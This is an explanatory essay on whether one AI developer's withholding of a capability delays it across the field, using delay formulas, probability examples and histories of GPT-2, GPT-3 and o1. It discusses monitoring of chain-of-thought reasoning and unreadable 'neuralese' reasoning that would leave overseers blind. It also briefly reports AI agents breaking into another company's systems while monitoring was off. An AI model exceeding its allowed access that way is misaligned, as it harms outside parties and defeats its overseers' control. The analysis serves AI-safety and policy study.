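# Whether one AI developer withholding a capability delays it across the field

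## What it means to withhold a capability

An AI developer withholds a capability it has or could have when it chooses not to build, release or describe it. Companies routinely do this for commercial reasons. A developer may also do it for safety, if it judges that a capability is dangerous or that nobody yet knows how to control a system that has it. Withholding the capability is meant to give safety research time to catch up. How much time it gives depends on other developers, who may be working on the same capability.

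Most of the companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose best models are at or near the highest capability of the time. A follower is a developer that reaches a particular capability after another developer has, so a company can lead in mathematics and follow in computer security. The field-wide delay is how much later a capability first appears at any developer, or becomes available to anyone, than it would have without the withholding.

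In the simplest version of the proposal, a developer withholds a single capability. Suppose current safety methods work tolerably well on current models but would fail if models gained that capability. The developer could leave it out, keep improving its models in other ways, and use the time to find safety methods that would still work once models have it.

Reasoning that people cannot read is the clearest candidate. Today's leading models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called the chain of thought. An automated monitor can search this record for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the record is informative. In the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones each time the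 model produces a piece of text. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to be written out as text and fed back in as input. On hard tasks, this means the model must do some of its reasoning in text that a monitor can read.

Researchers have built experimental designs that lift this constraint by feeding the network's internal numbers back into it without first turning them into words. The essay *What is neuralese?* calls this kind of reasoning neuralese and points out that overseers would then have only the model's behaviour to go on. Korbak and colleagues, among them researchers from all three companies named above, recommended that developers consider whether to proceed with such a design. They also suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy of a model if its reasoning became harder to follow during training. They did not ask for a firm commitment, because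 they thought that some kinds of training applied directly to the reasoning might improve safety more.

Long autonomous work is another candidate for withholding. Much oversight consists of people checking what an AI system has done, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company as Claude wrote more of the code. A system that works alone for days makes this worse. But the same ability is useful for safety research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over 800 cumulative hours, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people chose the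 problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Even so, a developer that denied this ability to its own safety researchers would lose some of the safety progress that the delay was meant to allow.

The proposal also assumes that the ability can be separated from everything else a model can do, which is doubtful for unreadable reasoning. Writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) said in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, was making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". This improvement requires neither an unusual architecture nor a decision to pursue the ability. Davies and Bearman (2026) wrote in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that they knew of no confirmed case of a frontier model that reasons in internal states instead of words. Yet OpenAI disclosed a substantial drop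 in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model, and Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models. To the extent that the ability arrives with general progress, a company can withhold it only by slowing that progress, which is a much greater sacrifice than skipping one feature.

### Four depths of withholding

The most thorough way to withhold an ability is not to train for it. Anthropic tried something like this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new model better than its predecessor in general but about level with it on cyber. Successful suppression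 would produce this pattern, but skills also advance unevenly without any intervention, so it is weak evidence that the effort worked. Anthropic had also already built a model that was stronger at hacking, so it left the ability out of one product without forgoing it altogether.

A developer can instead train the ability and keep it inside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Meanwhile, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

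Under a restricted release, only selected users get the model, usually with monitoring. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme.

The shallowest form of withholding is to release the model but hide the method behind it. Developers do this largely to hinder distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Distillation lets a follower skip some of the work of discovery, and a written-out chain of thought is especially useful for it because it contains the steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki said the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look acceptable, which could teach a model to conceal what it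 was doing. Preventing distillation was a secondary reason. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models give users only summaries of their reasoning.

This kind of secrecy makes it harder to verify that models are safe. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see raw chains of thought and the relevant details of a model's architecture, since otherwise nobody can check a developer's claims about how readable its models are. They accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to refuse, such as preventing rivals from training on the material. For example, press reports said GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports. Outside researchers therefore can't be sure about the feature that matters most for monitoring the model, even though customers are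 already using it.

### When a capability first exists, and when anyone can use it

Withholding a capability can delay both its first arrival, the date when any developer first has it, and its wide availability, the date when anyone who wants it can use it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offered a simple model of why the two dates are apart. Write a trained model's performance as

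*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computation for training and *f* stands for how efficiently that money turns into performance. Chips get cheaper per operation and algorithms need fewer operations, so *f* rises over time. A fixed budget then buys more performance, and a fixed level of performance needs a smaller budget. The biggest spenders reach each new capability first, and its price goes on falling until many others can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

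In the basic version of the model, every developer has the same *f*. A leader that keeps its methods secret has a higher *f* than its followers, which is how secrecy can slow them down even when the leader sells the product.

A capability is most widely available when it is in an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it, block some requests and cut people off. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can do none of this, and it cannot take them back. Pilz and colleagues call the resulting spread irreversible.

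A restricted release can delay a capability's wide availability but not its first arrival. In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model in January and would normally start selling it in March. It instead gives the model to fifty selected organisations and opens it to everyone in September. The capability still first arrives in January, when the model is finished. Wide availability moves from March to September, unless a rival starts selling an equally capable model in June, which would shorten the delay from six months to three. Keeping the model inside the company also leaves first arrival unchanged, and delays wide availability only until a rival sells an equivalent. The developer can delay first arrival only by deciding not to train for the ability, and even then only if no other developer achieves it by January.

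Which date matters depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse by criminals or terrorists, the date to delay is that of wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the interval between the two dates an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by fixing software or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner favours limited measures that lengthen the buffer but opposes trying to make it permanent. Toner says that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more ordinary computers.

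Toner explicitly leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Restricting release helps much less with that risk, because a model that its developer cannot control is dangerous as soon as it exists. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills in general terms: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In the best-known incident of 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and according to Mills the models responsible were unreleased. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI said afterwards that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the monitoring was not running.

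Internal use may even bring later capabilities forward. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), objected that a leading laboratory that keeps its best model for its own frontier research still advances the frontier, and increases its power over everyone else. Howard does not want a slowdown, but suggested a rule for those who do, which is that the leader should give everyone access to the model and not use it for frontier research. Howard thinks the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival with access could use the model to build a better one. The objection to internal-only use is stronger than the remedy, and Anthropic's own account supports the objection, since the company says that AI already makes it move much faster.

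### Time for one developer and time for the field

A developer that withholds a capability can keep using its safety methods on its own models for longer, even if no other developer cooperates. For example, if it declines to build a model whose reasoning is unreadable, its monitors keep working whatever its competitors do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls such choices individual capability restraint and distinguishes two versions. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down to work on safety until the others catch up, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind.

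Neither version protects the developer, or anyone else, from other companies' systems. Carlsmith points out that a lead provides only as much time as the lead is long, which may not be much if everyone is racing. When a company drops out, the companies that stay in continue to pose the risk it wanted to avoid. On that basis, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said when the company loosened its own safety policy that stopping training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Taken literally, this goes too far, since a company that trains no dangerous model cannot lose control of one, but it is a serious claim about the field as a whole. Anthropic repeated a milder form of it in *When AI builds itself*, which says that one laboratory could pause at once but that the pause would mainly change who is in front. Pachocki promised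 that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and added in the same sentence that broader interventions were required.

The benefit to a developer's own systems may also be too small to persuade the developer to act. Davies and Bearman observe that most frontier developers appear to regard readable reasoning as important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices to preserve it without assurance that its competitors will do the same. OpenAI measured the decline in GPT-6 Astra's readable reasoning, published the finding and still released the model.

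One developer's restraint can still help the others if it uses the time to produce safety methods and gives them away. Carlsmith sees this as a benefit even of dropping out, which frees resources for such work. But the methods must be ready while they still fit the models that other companies are building. If one developer spends a year improving monitors that rely on readable reasoning while its rivals move to designs that do not reason in words, the monitors will work only on its own models.

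## How to calculate the delay from one developer's restraint

A capability arrives in the field when the earliest developer reaches it. Let *T*ⱼ be the date on which developer *j* would get there if nobody held back. The field's arrival date is then the smallest of these dates. If developer *i* abstains, the field has to wait for the earliest of the others, and their dates may shift because *i* has dropped out. The field-wide delay is therefore

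delay = min over *j* ≠ *i* of (*T*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ) − min over all *j* of *T*ⱼ.

Here *s*ⱼ is the time rival *j* loses because it cannot see or copy *i*'s work, and *r*ⱼ is the time it gains from the staff, customers and market that *i*'s restraint frees up.

Suppose developer A would reach the capability in month 10, B in month 13 and C in month 18. If A abstains and nothing else changes, B reaches it in month 13 and the delay is three months, which is A's lead over B. Suppose instead that B had planned to study A's product and needs two extra months without it, but saves one month by hiring some of A's researchers. B then arrives in month 14 and the delay is four months. If B depended on A so heavily that it lost six months and saved none, C would arrive first, in month 18, and the delay would be eight months.

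The same formula works for wide availability if *T*ⱼ is the date developer *j* would put the capability on general sale. If developer *i* only postpones by *d* months, its date becomes *T*ᵢ + *d*, so the delay is at most *d* months if rivals' dates do not change.

A pause in research can also delay the developer itself by less than the length of the pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power quadruples every year whether or not it is doing capability research. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow its original path exactly a year behind using an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it used half, it would move faster than on the original path. On Gan's assumptions, a project that would have taken 18 months finishes about five months late after a twelve-month pause at the start.

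### What rivals lose and what they gain

Rivals can lose as much time as the leader was ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining capability gap. The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the follower catches up and would never close the gap by itself, so the follower also needs its own, slower research. It takes 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it would otherwise have stayed six months behind, the time lost, *s*, is about six months.

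These figures are inputs to a scenario, not measurements. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that the leading country was four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit such judgements, so the 81% follows from the 12 months and gives no independent support for it. The result also depends on the follower having much less computing power. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader but still starts it six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Rival frontier companies are probably closer to that case, so 12 months is too high an estimate of the delay when one of them holds back.

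The delay to rivals also depends on how much the developer reveals. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that anyone who learns that a problem has a solution has learned a great deal. They cite a history of the transistor which estimated that, by the end of 1947, about twenty-five organisations could have built one if they had known it was possible. A developer that trains a model, announces what it can do and then withholds it gives its rivals this kind of help, unlike a developer that never trains the model.

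Economic models of patent races describe one source of *r*. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that spend money to bring forward an uncertain completion date, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. In equilibrium, each firm spends less when it has more rivals. When one firm leaves, the others therefore spend more and speed up, so *r* is positive. Their extra effort only partly makes up for the missing firm, so the first invention still comes later than if that firm had stayed. An AI developer might instead feel less pressure and slow down when a rival holds back, which would make *r* negative.

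### An example with five developers

Setting *s* and *r* to zero shows how much the number of developers matters by itself. Suppose five developers are working towards a capability, and their arrival times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 months. The rate is λ = 1/24 per month, so each developer has roughly a 4% chance of succeeding in any month, however long it has been trying. The probability that a given developer has not succeeded by month *t* is e^(−λ*t*).

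The field still lacks the capability at month *t* only if none of the five developers has succeeded. Because their times are independent, the probability of this is the product of their individual probabilities of not having succeeded, which is e^(−5λ*t*). The time to the first success therefore follows an exponential distribution with five times the rate for one developer. Sheffield shows the general case in *Exponential random variables*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The mean of an exponential distribution is one divided by its rate, so the expected first arrival is 24/5 = 4.8 months.

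If one developer, chosen in advance, abstains, four remain and the expected time to the first arrival is 24/4 = 6 months. Its restraint adds 1.2 months.

The delay is much longer if the abstaining developer would have been first. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so a developer that has not yet succeeded has the same expected wait as it did at the start. When the leader would have arrived, the earliest of the other four therefore still needs another 24/4 = 6 months on average, and the field waits 10.8 months instead of 4.8. This is consistent with the earlier result of 1.2 months, because a developer chosen in advance has a one-in-five chance of being the leader and its restraint causes no delay otherwise, which makes the average delay 6/5 = 1.2 months.

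The same calculation works for larger groups chosen in advance:

| Developers abstaining | Expected first arrival (months) | Total delay (months) | Added by the last to join (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24/5 = 4.8 | 0 | – |
| One | 24/4 = 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two | 24/3 = 8 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Three | 24/2 = 12 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Four | 24/1 = 24 | 19.2 | 12 |

Each additional developer that withholds the capability adds more delay than the one before, for two reasons. Its restraint causes a delay only if it would have been the first of those still working to build the capability, and this becomes likelier as others drop out. The wait for the next developer also gets longer, because fewer are left. Just before the fourth developer joins, it is one of two still working. It has a one-in-two chance of being the earlier, and if it is, the field waits another 24 months on average for the last one,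 so its restraint adds an average of 12 months. The first developer to join had a one-in-five chance of being the earliest, and the wait for the next would have averaged six months, so its restraint added an average of 1.2 months.

A developer acting alone therefore gets the least delay for giving up the capability. It adds 1.2 months, while the fourth developer to join adds ten times as much for the same sacrifice. With ten developers instead of five, the effect is even smaller, and one developer chosen in advance adds about eight days.

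The exponential distribution probably exaggerates these delays, because under it a developer that has worked on a problem for a year is no closer to solving it than on the first day. Real projects accumulate progress, which makes their completion dates more predictable. Suppose each developer is equally likely to reach the capability at any time between month 18 and month 30. The mean is still 24 months, but the delay is now only 0.4 months if a developer chosen in advance abstains, two months if the leader abstains, and four months if four developers abstain.

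### When developers depend on the same chips and ideas

Frontier developers buy similar chips and read many of the same papers, so their dates are not independent. Suppose that each developer's arrival time is the sum of a common wait *C*, for the hardware and ideas that everyone needs, and an individual wait *E*ⱼ. The common part appears in both halves of the delay formula and cancels out. With *s* and *r* still at zero, this leaves

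delay = min over *j* ≠ *i* of *E*ⱼ − min over all *j* of *E*ⱼ.

If the common wait is 18 months and the individual waits are exponential with a mean of six months, the average developer still takes 24 months. But the expected first arrival is 18 + 6/5 = 19.2 months, and every delay in the table is a quarter as long. If one developer chosen in advance abstains, the field is delayed by 0.3 months, or about nine days. The delay is 1.5 months if the leader abstains and 4.8 months if four developers do. If everyone arrives as soon as the right chip goes on sale, abstaining doesn't delay the field unless all five do it.

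The history of science gives some reason to expect rival developers to reach a capability at about the same time. Dasgupta and Maskin observe that separate teams often make the same discovery independently. They say this is to be expected when similar teams pursue similar projects, even if there are only a few teams. They quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who said that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and very soon. They also argue that winner-takes-all races lead teams to choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society. This means that a developer achieves least by withholding the ideas its rivals are also likely to be pursuing.

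However, developers' dates can be correlated without shortening the delay. Suppose the capability is equally likely to be easy or hard, and nobody knows which. Each of the five developers takes 12 months on average if it is easy and 36 if it is hard, so their dates are correlated. If one developer, chosen in advance, withholds the capability, the delay is 0.6 months in the easy case and 1.8 in the hard one, which still averages 1.2. Common causes shorten the delay only when they bring developers' dates closer together.

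There is also an exception when all the other developers have been building on the abstaining developer's publications. If it stops publishing, that slows them all down, and if they all lose the same amount of time, that full amount is added to the delay.

### When the abstainer is not the leader

If *s* and *r* are zero, a developer that would not have been first causes no delay by abstaining. In the example with A, B and C, A still arrives in month 10 whether or not B takes part. B's restraint can also bring the capability forward. If B's researchers leave in frustration and join A, and A finishes a month sooner as a result, the delay is minus one month.

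A follower's restraint can still matter if the leader also abstains. The capability is delayed by three months if only A abstains and not at all if only B does. If both abstain, the delay is eight months, because the field has to wait for C. Five of those months depend on B's restraint, since B would otherwise have replaced A.

A developer rarely knows whether it would be the first to build a capability that nobody has yet. When it doesn't know, the expected delay from its restraint is its chance of being first multiplied by the expected wait for the next developer. If one of the five developers works twice as fast as the others, averaging 12 months instead of 24, it has a one-in-three chance of being first. Its restraint then adds two months on average, compared with 1.2 if all five worked at the same speed. If it works at half the others' speed, averaging 48 months, it has a one-in-nine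 chance of being first, and its restraint adds about 0.7 months. A developer has to make this estimate separately for each capability.

### The least cautious judgement decides

The examples so far take the number of abstainers as given. In practice each developer decides for itself whether a capability is too dangerous to build, and may be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when several independent actors can each take a step that affects everyone. It finds that somebody takes the step too often, even if all of them care only about the common good, which it calls the unilateralist's curse.

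In their model, a step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. None of the *N* actors knows *V*. Each sees it with a random error and goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. One actor wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them does is

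*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that the true value is −1. A single actor then wrongly estimates a positive value about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. This happens even though none of them is reckless or biased, because the group's decision follows its most favourable estimate, which is usually too high when there are many estimates.

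Suppose the five actors are AI developers and the step is building a dangerous capability. If one of them decides never to build it, the chance that somebody does falls only from 58% to 50%. If a second also abstains, the chance falls to 40%, with a third to 29%, and with a fourth to 16%. As in the table of delays, each additional developer who abstains has a larger effect than the one before.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. One method is to demand a higher estimate of a step's value before going ahead. If the true values of possible steps also follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, instead of zero. Another method is to hold a majority vote, which in their five-actor example does almost as well as knowing the true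 value. As a real case of scientists deferring to a group decision, they cite the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists began in 1974 and kept until they met to discuss its safety at Asilomar in February 1975. All these remedies need the other actors to take part, because a developer that raises only its own threshold leaves the decision to those that have not raised theirs.

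The model assumes that developers act on their estimates of a capability's value to society. A company that expects to profit may go ahead even when it estimates that value to be negative, which makes the chance of a mistaken step higher than the formula gives. The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent, which could bias the result in either direction. Developers who rely on the same evidence are less likely to disagree, but one shared mistake could lead all of them to build the capability.

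Critics object that acting without the group's approval has often turned out well. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their principle. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right amount.

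This objection matters most when people disagree about whether a capability is harmful at all. If the capability would do more good than harm, having many independent developers is an advantage, because one of them will probably build it even if others are too cautious. A single developer that withholds a capability therefore makes little difference, whether it is mistakenly withholding something harmless or correctly withholding something dangerous.

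### An attempt to estimate one company's effect

To estimate the delay in a real case, we have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to do this for OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They argued about how much later artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Their exchange is in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), where Christiano defended having helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used this method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, for ChatGPT.

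Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, out of a 2023 total of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5% on that broad definition of investment, and thought it might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks. Christiano's overall estimate of the delay from not releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks, and Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka guessed that each dollar of the new money would bring general AI forward three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI spending, because a good part of it would aim more directly at that goal. Habryka also saw a smaller chance that the release had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

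They were mostly estimating the formula's *s*, the time that rivals would have lost without seeing the product succeed. Christiano objected to a large figure mainly because he thought the gap between what language models could do and what the public believed they could do would have closed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. The right question was therefore how much sooner the investment came because of the release.

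Christiano also warned that such estimates tend to add up to too much. If someone credits ChatGPT, the founding of OpenAI, the Transformer and Google's decisions about its own models each with a large share of the growth in AI, the shares can total far more than the whole. He later softened this point because independent influences partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically move the total by only about $100 billion. Several large individual effects can therefore be compatible with a modest overall range, but this does not show that any particular estimate is right.

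The lowest and highest figures in the exchange differ by a factor of 16, although both people knew the field well and were discussing a famous product with a known release date. They guessed at every step: how much extra investment the release brought, how much more that investment did for general AI than other spending, and how much time it saved. A developer deciding whether to withhold an unannounced capability would have to make the same guesses before seeing how any rival reacts.

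## How soon rivals develop the same capability themselves

The dates of past releases can narrow some of these guesses, because they show how long rivals took to match the models that OpenAI and others announced.

Frontier developers tend to reach the same capabilities at around the same time, partly because they use the same chips and research. Google published the Transformer in 2017, for example, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers also measure themselves on the same public tests, so each company can see where it is behind. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the reasoning model o1 with scores in competitive programming, graduate-level science and the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported scores for its own model,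 R1, in all three. And because the companies want the same customers, when a capability earns money for one, the rest have an obvious reason to develop it.

### What lists of simultaneous discoveries can show

Ogburn and Thomas (1922) argued in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. They listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 such cases in 1961 and, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), remarked that several people had also discovered simultaneous discovery independently. If AI capabilities develop in the same way, one developer withholding a capability would hardly delay it across the field.

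The lists are weaker evidence than they look. INSEAD Knowledge notes that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about when two ideas count as the same. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy points out a more serious problem. The lists leave out ideas that only one person had, so they can't be used to work out how often a second person was close to the same discovery.

Studies that count discoveries made only once as well as those made more than once find that second discoverers are rare. The economists Hill and Stein, whose work Clancy reviews, studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared database before publishing, which shows when two teams were working on the same problem. Only 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar rate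 of about 2.5% per project.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate what happens when a researcher drops an idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). But researchers concentrate on problems they know to be important. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the annual chance is 10%, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years falls to 12%.

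Clancy concludes that the ideas most likely to stay lost are those whose importance becomes clear only later. During the Cold War, for example, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. One developer's restraint should therefore matter more when rivals do not yet know a capability is worth pursuing than when everyone already wants it.

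### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write about a page of coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the trained model because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It also withheld the training data and training code, but published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and an outline of how it had gathered the data by following links from popular Reddit posts. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

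Capable teams caught up with GPT-2 in three to six months. By May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model called Grover. In August, the chip company NVIDIA trained a GPT-2 model more than five times as large as the original. That month, OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its work.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling soon trained their own full-size version of GPT-2, using cloud computing worth about $50,000. They adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. They mainly had to reconstruct the dataset, because OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned the text. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran, and they put it online for anyone to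 download.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November, nine months after announcing it. By then, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had released larger models. A version built by students had come out between August and November, so withholding GPT-2 delayed its wide availability by six to nine months, though it did not delay its initial development.

Some of that delay depended on other groups' choices. The AI company Hugging Face, the Grover team and the start-up AI21 Labs also withheld their largest models, and by August several groups had a full-size GPT-2 but none had published it. Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

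### GPT-3 and the followers' missing chips

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it, but did not release the parameters. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Cottier traced how similar models spread to other developers. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately, came 23 months after the paper.

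Rivals trying to match GPT-3 had most of the method from the start, because OpenAI published the model's design, training process and settings. The cost of computing slowed them most, followed by a shortage of people who had trained such large models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computation for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta needed about $6 million, partly because of better chips and published software.

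Hiding technical details made much less difference. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group with fewer resources, by two months. Copying GPT-3's published settings saved EleutherAI about one month.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they lacked only the knowledge of how useful it would be and how predictably language models improve with scale. OpenAI's papers provided that knowledge. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published them, another developer would have needed about six months to build a model as good as GPT-3 or to discover the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is close to what the delay formula is meant to estimate, but it rests largely on judgement. It may also be too low for the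 model itself, since a rival could have discovered the scaling laws first and then needed more time to use them.

Publication dates can misrepresent how far apart developers are. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had held that paper back for about four months, so the gap between the two models was closer to eleven months. DeepMind published the Gopher paper a year after finishing the model, so the two papers came out 19 months apart.

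### How DeepSeek matched a hidden method

OpenAI revealed far less about o1. When it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published test scores and said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively. It published no technical report and hid the chain of thought from users.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the company had to work out for itself. DeepSeek needed a reward that a model could not easily cheat, so it gave the model problems with answers that a program could check. The program compared final answers with known solutions for mathematics and ran tests for code. The researchers avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such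 judges during long training.

They also needed an affordable way to learn from these rewards. In their method, called GRPO, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a score relative to the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r* is the reward for that answer. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The usual method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards, and GRPO replaces it with the group average.

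Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek's existing language model, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so the researchers added further training stages to produce R1. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

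R1 matched o1 on one measure but fell short on another. Four days after its release, R1 tied with o1 for first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, R1 scored 139.7, above o1-preview's 135.8 but below the 142.7 of the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

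Other developers besides DeepSeek also followed OpenAI. In October 2024, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin et al., 2024) described an academic attempt to reproduce o1 from the little that OpenAI had disclosed. In November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) compared several other attempts, including k0-math, Skywork o1 and an early version of R1. Not all of these were serious rivals. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) noted that two early projects only prompted existing models to reflect on their answers, and did not test the results on reasoning benchmarks. But Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models on the market by the end of February 2025.

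### The effect of knowing that something works

OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but releasing the model revealed that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that this fact mattered more than the method. Researchers had long speculated that models would gain new abilities if they did more computation while answering, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the idea would succeed at scale. After the release, competitors shifted their efforts to the approach because they knew it could work.

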